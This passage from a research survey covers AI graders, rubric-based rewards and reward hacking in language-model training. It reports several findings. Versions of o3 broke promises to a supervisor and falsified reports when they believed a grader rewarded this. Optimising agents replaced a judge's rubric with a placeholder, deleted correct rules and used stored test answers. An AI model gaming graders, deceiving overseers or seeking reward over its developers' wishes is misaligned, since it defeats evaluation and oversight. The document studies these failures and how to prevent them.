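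In the experiments, though, high-scoring and low-scoring answers were usually about equally faulty. In a separate test on reward hacking, training without selection worked about as well as choosing from up to 16 answers. Africa and Mani therefore attribute most of the effects to the kind of text the models trained on rather than to which answers scored best. The formula describes a real danger of self-grading, but it doesn't explain most of their results.

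The pattern changed in the largest models. In ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose by an average of 23.0 points and did not fall in any run, while emergent misalignment fell by 22.2 points. These results are tentative because each combination of model and method had only one run, but they suggest that a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

The biggest improvements came from a method with no grading, which trains a model to process a prompt the same way with or without a misleading cue. One version reduced reward hacking by 55.2 points. But models trained this way averaged 28% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge where random guessing scores 25%, so they may have hacked less partly because they had become less capable.

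All these faults were artificial. Africa and Mani taught the models sycophancy with about 20 arithmetic examples. A habit that a model picks up over months of ordinary training may be harder or easier to remove.

### Siding with the grader

Training against a grader could also create a new bad value. A model might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves like one that follows the developer's wishes.

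Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. These versions had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that the public used. The method has three steps:

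1. A language model writes thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. They describe a grader that rewards one behaviour and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, that wants the opposite.
2. One copy of o3 trains on these documents. Another copy trains on a set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same tasks, without the documents in front of them.

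The documents never describe how an AI model behaves, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$\text{gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often the model shows behaviour $f$. The first term is the rate when the model believes that the grader $G$ rewards $f$ and the other party $D$ wants the opposite. The second is the rate when the preferences are reversed. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

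Højmark and colleagues first used harmless coding habits, such as writing single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late versions of o3, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so later versions were not just more responsive to authority in general.

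The researchers then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
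| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before it trained on any documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. The model became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A similar pattern appeared in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

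Another experiment supports the measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of GPT-OSS-120B to cheat on coding tests. On one coding habit, this version's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. But the o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The increase was also weaker or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks.

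These experiments concern graders in general and don't show that self-grading is worse. The researchers didn't vary who did the grading, and the documents described an automated code grader, not a copy of o3. OpenAI's post about the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), doesn't say whether the company's own models graded o3 during training. A reward-seeking model acting as a grader might give the verdicts it expects its own training to reward. That would be a serious problem for self-grading, but it is speculation, and the study doesn't test it.

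A model that is honest because it expects a grader to reward honesty can pass a safety evaluation that tests for honesty, whether the judge is a copy of the model, a rival's model or a person. Anthropic has found possible signs that Claude is aware of graders. Højmark and colleagues cite its report that a monitor of Opus 4.8's internal activity detected such awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. A model can be aware of a grader without obeying it, but evaluators can't distinguish the two from its answers alone. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend checking for reward-seeking in versions saved during training as well as in the finished model.

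## What can tie a grader to something outside the loop?

A housing lawyer could point out that the fourteen-day law doesn't exist, but no lawyer can read every email in a training run. Researchers therefore look for ways to use a small amount of outside information to improve a very large number of grades. This information may be people's preferences, experts' scores, the outcome of a task or the result of a programmed check. Several methods also revise the rubric during training, which may add new facts or only another model's opinion.

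### Learning to predict preferences

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train a rubric writer and a grader together on pairs of answers with a known preference. Their method, Rubric-ARM, starts with two copies of Qwen3-8B. The writer sees only the prompt, and the grader then uses its rubric to choose between the answers. Training alternates between two phases:

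1. The writer stays fixed. The grader earns a reward for choosing the preferred answer and for addressing each criterion in the required format.
2. The grader stays fixed. The writer earns a reward if its rubric leads the grader to the preferred answer.

The grader and the writer are trained separately, because if both were updated at once, each would have to adapt to the other while it was still changing. The grader is trained first because the writer's early updates are noisier. After training, the pair chose correctly 74.8% of the time on a set of preference benchmarks, compared with 58.9% when the untrained model filled both roles.

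Rubrics from a writer trained with one grader may not work as well with another. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini was tested on a different set of tests and chose correctly 68.5% of the time when given such rubrics, compared with 70.1% when given rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote from the prompt alone. The writer may have learned to suit the grader it was trained with, or Gemini may just have more knowledge.

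Some of the preferences also come from a model rather than people. The warm-up stage, for example, draws on UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated the answers. And the pairs are fixed in advance, so they can't include examples of a trick that the policy learns later.

### Verified outcomes and expert scores

An AI agent can split a task into subtasks and hand each one to another copy of itself. A program can often check the final result, but the agent invents the subtasks as it goes, so nobody has prepared tests for them. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a rubric for each subtask before the copy starts work. The same model later scores the work against that rubric, and the score becomes the copy's reward.

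The same weights write the rubrics and solve the subtasks. If the task reward trained both, they could adapt to each other, so that rubric scores rise while the work stays the same. Lyu and colleagues therefore train rubric writing separately. They duplicate the environment at the moment of delegation, have the agent attempt the subtask several times, and establish which attempts succeeded. The loss for a rubric is

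$$\text{loss}=\operatorname{mean}\bigl[\max\bigl(0,\ m-(s_a-s_b)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the rubric scores of two attempts, $a$ is the attempt with the better verified outcome, and $m$ is a required margin. The mean covers every such pair. With a margin of 0.2, a success that scores 0.7 and a failure that scores 0.6 give a loss of 0.1. If the failure scores 0.9, the loss is 0.4.

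The trained agent beat earlier agents of this kind by an average of 5.4 points on one benchmark and 13.1 on another. Its own rubrics also worked better as a reward than a judge's direct verdicts, but only after this training. Some outcomes aren't objective, though, because an external judge decides whether a subtask succeeded when the environment can't check it, and the judge's mistakes also affect the rubrics.

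No ordinary program can check a proof written in prose, so *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) started with scores from mathematicians, who gave each proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor gaps and 0 if it was fundamentally wrong. The grader's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and theirs. But a grader that correctly gave a bad proof 0 got the full reward even if it had invented the error it cited.

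The experts therefore rated the grader's criticisms too, and a second grader learned to predict those ratings. The two rewards were multiplied, so the first grader could lose its whole reward by inventing an error. The average quality of its criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but this was measured by the second grader, which had also supplied part of the reward.

The policy also has to assess its own proof. The proof's score counts for 0.76 of the reward and the self-assessment for 0.24. A worthless proof can earn 0.24 if the policy rates it as worthless and explains why, but it earns nothing if the policy rates it as perfect. Before the researchers introduced this reward, the policy tended to label its proofs correct even when the grader easily found errors.

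As the proofs got better, their errors became harder for people to find. In the last two rounds of training, the graders labelled all the new proofs themselves. The first grader wrote many independent criticisms of each proof, and the lowest score stood only if the second grader confirmed enough of the criticisms behind it. This works because checking a stated error is easier than finding one. The labels agreed well with experts' judgments, according to the paper. But if every criticism misses an error, the proof gets the top score of 1, and the grader learns to accept that error.

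Experts also marked the final results. With a long search at test time, the model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

### A programmed check against self-praise

The model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* predicts what a computer will display after an agent's action. During training, it began to add remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its ratings without making its predictions more accurate. The Qwen team took three measures against this:

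- For some of the tasks, a program checks the prediction and marks it right or wrong.
- The judge's instructions separate content that has only one correct form from content that can vary. The first kind has to match exactly, so praise there earns nothing.
- A filter removes the model's reasoning, so the judge sees only the prediction.

The judge's ratings count nine times as much as the programmed check. The ratings are averaged on a scale from 1 to 5 and multiplied by 5, while the check gives 0 or 25. If this weighting applies to each prediction, failing the check lowers the score by 2.5 points, and an extra point on the average rating raises it by 4.5. Self-praise that raised the average by just over half a point would therefore make up for a failed check. The check limits the damage from self-praise but can't prevent it, and the team doesn't report how much each measure contributed.

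### Revising the rubric at every step

All of these methods help a grader judge more accurately, but a fixed rubric can still omit whatever the policy learns to exploit. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria during training by comparing the current policy with an earlier version. Each step works as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt. A control model, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step, writes the same number.
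2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs, normally eight, and lists important differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns these differences into weighted criteria and removes duplicates, which leaves about eight.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the policy's answers against the original and new criteria together.
5. GRPO updates the policy. The next step starts again from the original rubric.

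Suppose the policy has begun to end its landlord emails with "This letter is clear and effective", and the control model has not. o3-mini can detect the difference and add a penalty for self-praise. But if both models cite the fourteen-day law, o3-mini has no difference to detect, and if only the policy cites it, o3-mini might reward the email for being specific.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several kinds of rubric and measured how often it won on AlpacaEval:

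| Rubric | Wins | Wins, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed, by o3-mini | 39.5% | 28.2% |
| Fixed, by people | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| By people, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| By people, plus criteria from pairs (control: starting model) | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| By people, plus criteria from pairs (control: previous step) | 55.0% | 30.4% |

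Revising the human rubrics raised scores by up to 8.6 points. Once scores were adjusted for length, the fixed rubrics had no benefit, and the revised ones beat them by 2.4 to 3.5 points. On GPQA-Diamond, whose answers are known, accuracy rose from 36.2% with fixed human rubrics to at most 38.1% with revised ones, a difference of about four questions.

The paper also offers a theoretical argument. If $g_U$ is the training update under the true standard and $g_R$ the update under the rubric, then

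$$\|g_U-g_R\|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

where $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. However, the argument assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs to the true standard, and o3-mini can't guarantee that.

### New facts or another opinion?

Comparing answers shows the rubric writer what the policy is currently doing, but o3-mini still judges whether that behaviour is good or bad. Correcting a false judgement requires information about the world, and the revision methods differ in how much of it they use.

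*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses the most outside material. It trains a model to search the web and scientific papers, then write long answers with citations. GPT-4.1 writes the initial rubric from search results. At each training step, it also reads the model's answers and the documents they draw on, then adds criteria for useful new facts and penalties for new faults, such as copying sources word for word, which makes the citations look accurate. The system drops criteria on which all the answers score the same and keeps those with the widest spread of scores.

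In an experiment with fixed rubrics, the average score on four benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 55.6 with criteria a model wrote from memory, and to 56.7 with criteria based on search results. Revising the search-based rubrics during training added up to 2 more points. When Qwen3-8B, the policy's own starting model, both wrote the rubrics and did the grading, the gain was still 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 for the GPT models. Search therefore seems to make up for some of the difference between weak and strong graders. Search would probably also help with the landlord's law, unless it finds the same web pages that misled the model.

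EvoRubrics, by Ding and colleagues, allows a comparison with and without an outside standard. One Qwen3 model has two sets of adjustable weights, one for answering medical questions and the other for writing rubrics. The rubric writer earns rewards for spreading out the scores, covering different topics, resembling the physicians' rubrics, and helping the policy improve its answers. A "fully self-supervised" version never uses the physicians' rubrics. The table gives the share of available points that Qwen3-4B earned:

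| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 56.0% |
| Physicians' fixed rubrics | 27.8% | 42.2% |
| Rezaei and colleagues' method | 8.0% | 38.7% |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6% | 60.5% |
| EvoRubrics without physicians' rubrics | 34.0% | 41.7% |

Without the physicians' rubrics, the model kept most of its gain on HealthBench, which supplied the training prompts, but fell far below the untrained model on the other medical benchmark. Part of that drop came before reinforcement learning, when training the model to imitate another model's answers lowered its score to 45.7%. The self-supervised version also relied on an outside model, DeepSeek-V3.2, for grading in both training and testing.

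The poor result for Rezaei and colleagues' method suggests its benefits depend heavily on the setting. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the method scored 37.7% on HealthBench, about the same as the 38.3% for fixed rubrics. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences mean little.

Lyu and colleagues found that rewarding a wide spread of scores made their agent worse, because the spread mostly reflected how difficult the subtasks were. For the landlord email, a criterion about citing a legal deadline could spread the scores widely and still reward the wrong answers.

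Rubric Armor revises the rubric before training begins, without using any answers from the policy. An attacker model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If a judge confirms the fault, a repairer revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad answer now fails. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the next-best method. But the attacker, judge and repairer are all the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It can expose a careless omission in the rubric, but if it treats the fourteen-day law as real, it won't mark an email wrong for citing that law.

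### A grader trained without labels

*RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) seems to show that a grader can improve without outside information. Qwen3.5-9B grades an answer eight times against a rubric. A copy of the same model, updated after every step, scores the accuracy of each grading from 0 to 4. That score is the only reward, and it is assigned without using correct verdicts.

The format of the score mattered. When the copy answered yes or no, as the grader did, training made both more likely to write "yes", and the reward rose by half while accuracy stayed the same. Using a single number from 0 to 4 instead removed this link, and accuracy then rose with the reward.

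Even so, the improvement didn't last. The table shows the grader's accuracy on different tests, except for the summaries, where it shows the correlation with human ratings:

| Test | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard criteria | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Full rubrics | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| HealthBench | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Summaries | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

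A developer who watched only the hard criteria would have kept training. Liu and colleagues instead stop when the following measure peaks:

$$V=\frac{A+2(1-e)}{3}$$

Here $A$ is the grader's accuracy and $e$ is the copy's average error as a fraction of its scale. The error counts double because the reward depends on the difference between two scores, either of which can be wrong. Both $A$ and $e$ come from 100 examples that people have verified, so RecurSE needs human labels to decide when to stop, though not to compute the reward.

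At step 130, $V$ was 0.742, with a 95% interval from 0.685 to 0.797, so the rule identifies a promising range of steps more reliably than an exact step. The paper's conclusion that the grader and its checker have to improve together seems too strong. A fixed 27-billion-parameter checker did much worse on HealthBench, at 79.8%, but slightly better on two of the other tests. The late decline was also much smaller in the experiment with a 27-billion-parameter grader.

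### When the outside check goes wrong

A judge tuned on a small set of verified examples can overfit to them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes AI agents that improve by rewriting prompts, without changing any weights. One system tuned a judge that rates code quality from 1 to 5. The judge gave exactly the same rating as people 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but agreement was only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

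The drop was probably larger than it looks. If the 15 are part of the 54 and kept their ratings, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. But those 39 labels came from another model that Wahi had calibrated against the engineers' ratings, so some of the disagreements may be due to that model's mistakes.

Programmed checks also failed. In an early version, the optimiser replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software silently recorded a 3 for everything. The original judge had given many 4s and 5s, which were further from the human average than a constant 3. The average error therefore fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder. In another case, a software bug had marked faulty contracts as compliant, and the optimiser deleted correct tax rules from its prompt to match the false labels.

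Agents also found stored answers and scored 47 out of 47 on a contract test where they scored 68.1% without them. The cheating was detectable because they passed a case whose official answer was wrong, which they could not have done honestly. Wahi now plants such cases, keeps some test cases hidden from the optimiser, and never lets a model's approval override a failed programmed check.

### Costs and tasks out of reach

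Programmed checks take the least compute to run, but someone has to write them, and they cover only what a program can recognise. Correct answers to a small share of the problems may be enough. In Rentschler and Roberts's maths experiments, answers to 10% or even 1% of the problems prevented a collapse. Having the grader answer each question before grading requires no labels, but it helps only with questions the grader can solve. The self-internalization gap of Mahmoud and colleagues doesn't need a grader, but it can't detect a fault that the rubric leaves out.

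Expert scores can be used for more kinds of tasks, but they cost more. DeepSeek needed mathematicians to assess both the proofs and the criticisms. The method also depends on experts agreeing about what counts as an error, which is easier in mathematics than in fiction. Lyu and colleagues' agents need an environment that the researchers can copy and replay, which is possible for a text-based game but not for interactions with a real patient or landlord.

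Revising rubrics during training adds work to every step. Rezaei and colleagues' method needs a second set of answers and eight comparisons for each prompt, and it nearly doubles the number of criteria to grade in their general dataset. DR Tulu's final training run took 27,000 GPU hours, or about ten weeks on its 16 GPUs. Rubric Armor revises rubrics before training, with up to seven rounds of attack and repair for each prompt, but it can't respond to what the policy later learns.

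For the landlord email, a search or a lawyer can settle whether the law exists, and a program can check for a date. People can say which of two emails sounds firmer without being rude, though they may disagree. The tenant cares most about whether the landlord repairs the heating, but that may take weeks to find out and may depend on much more than the email.
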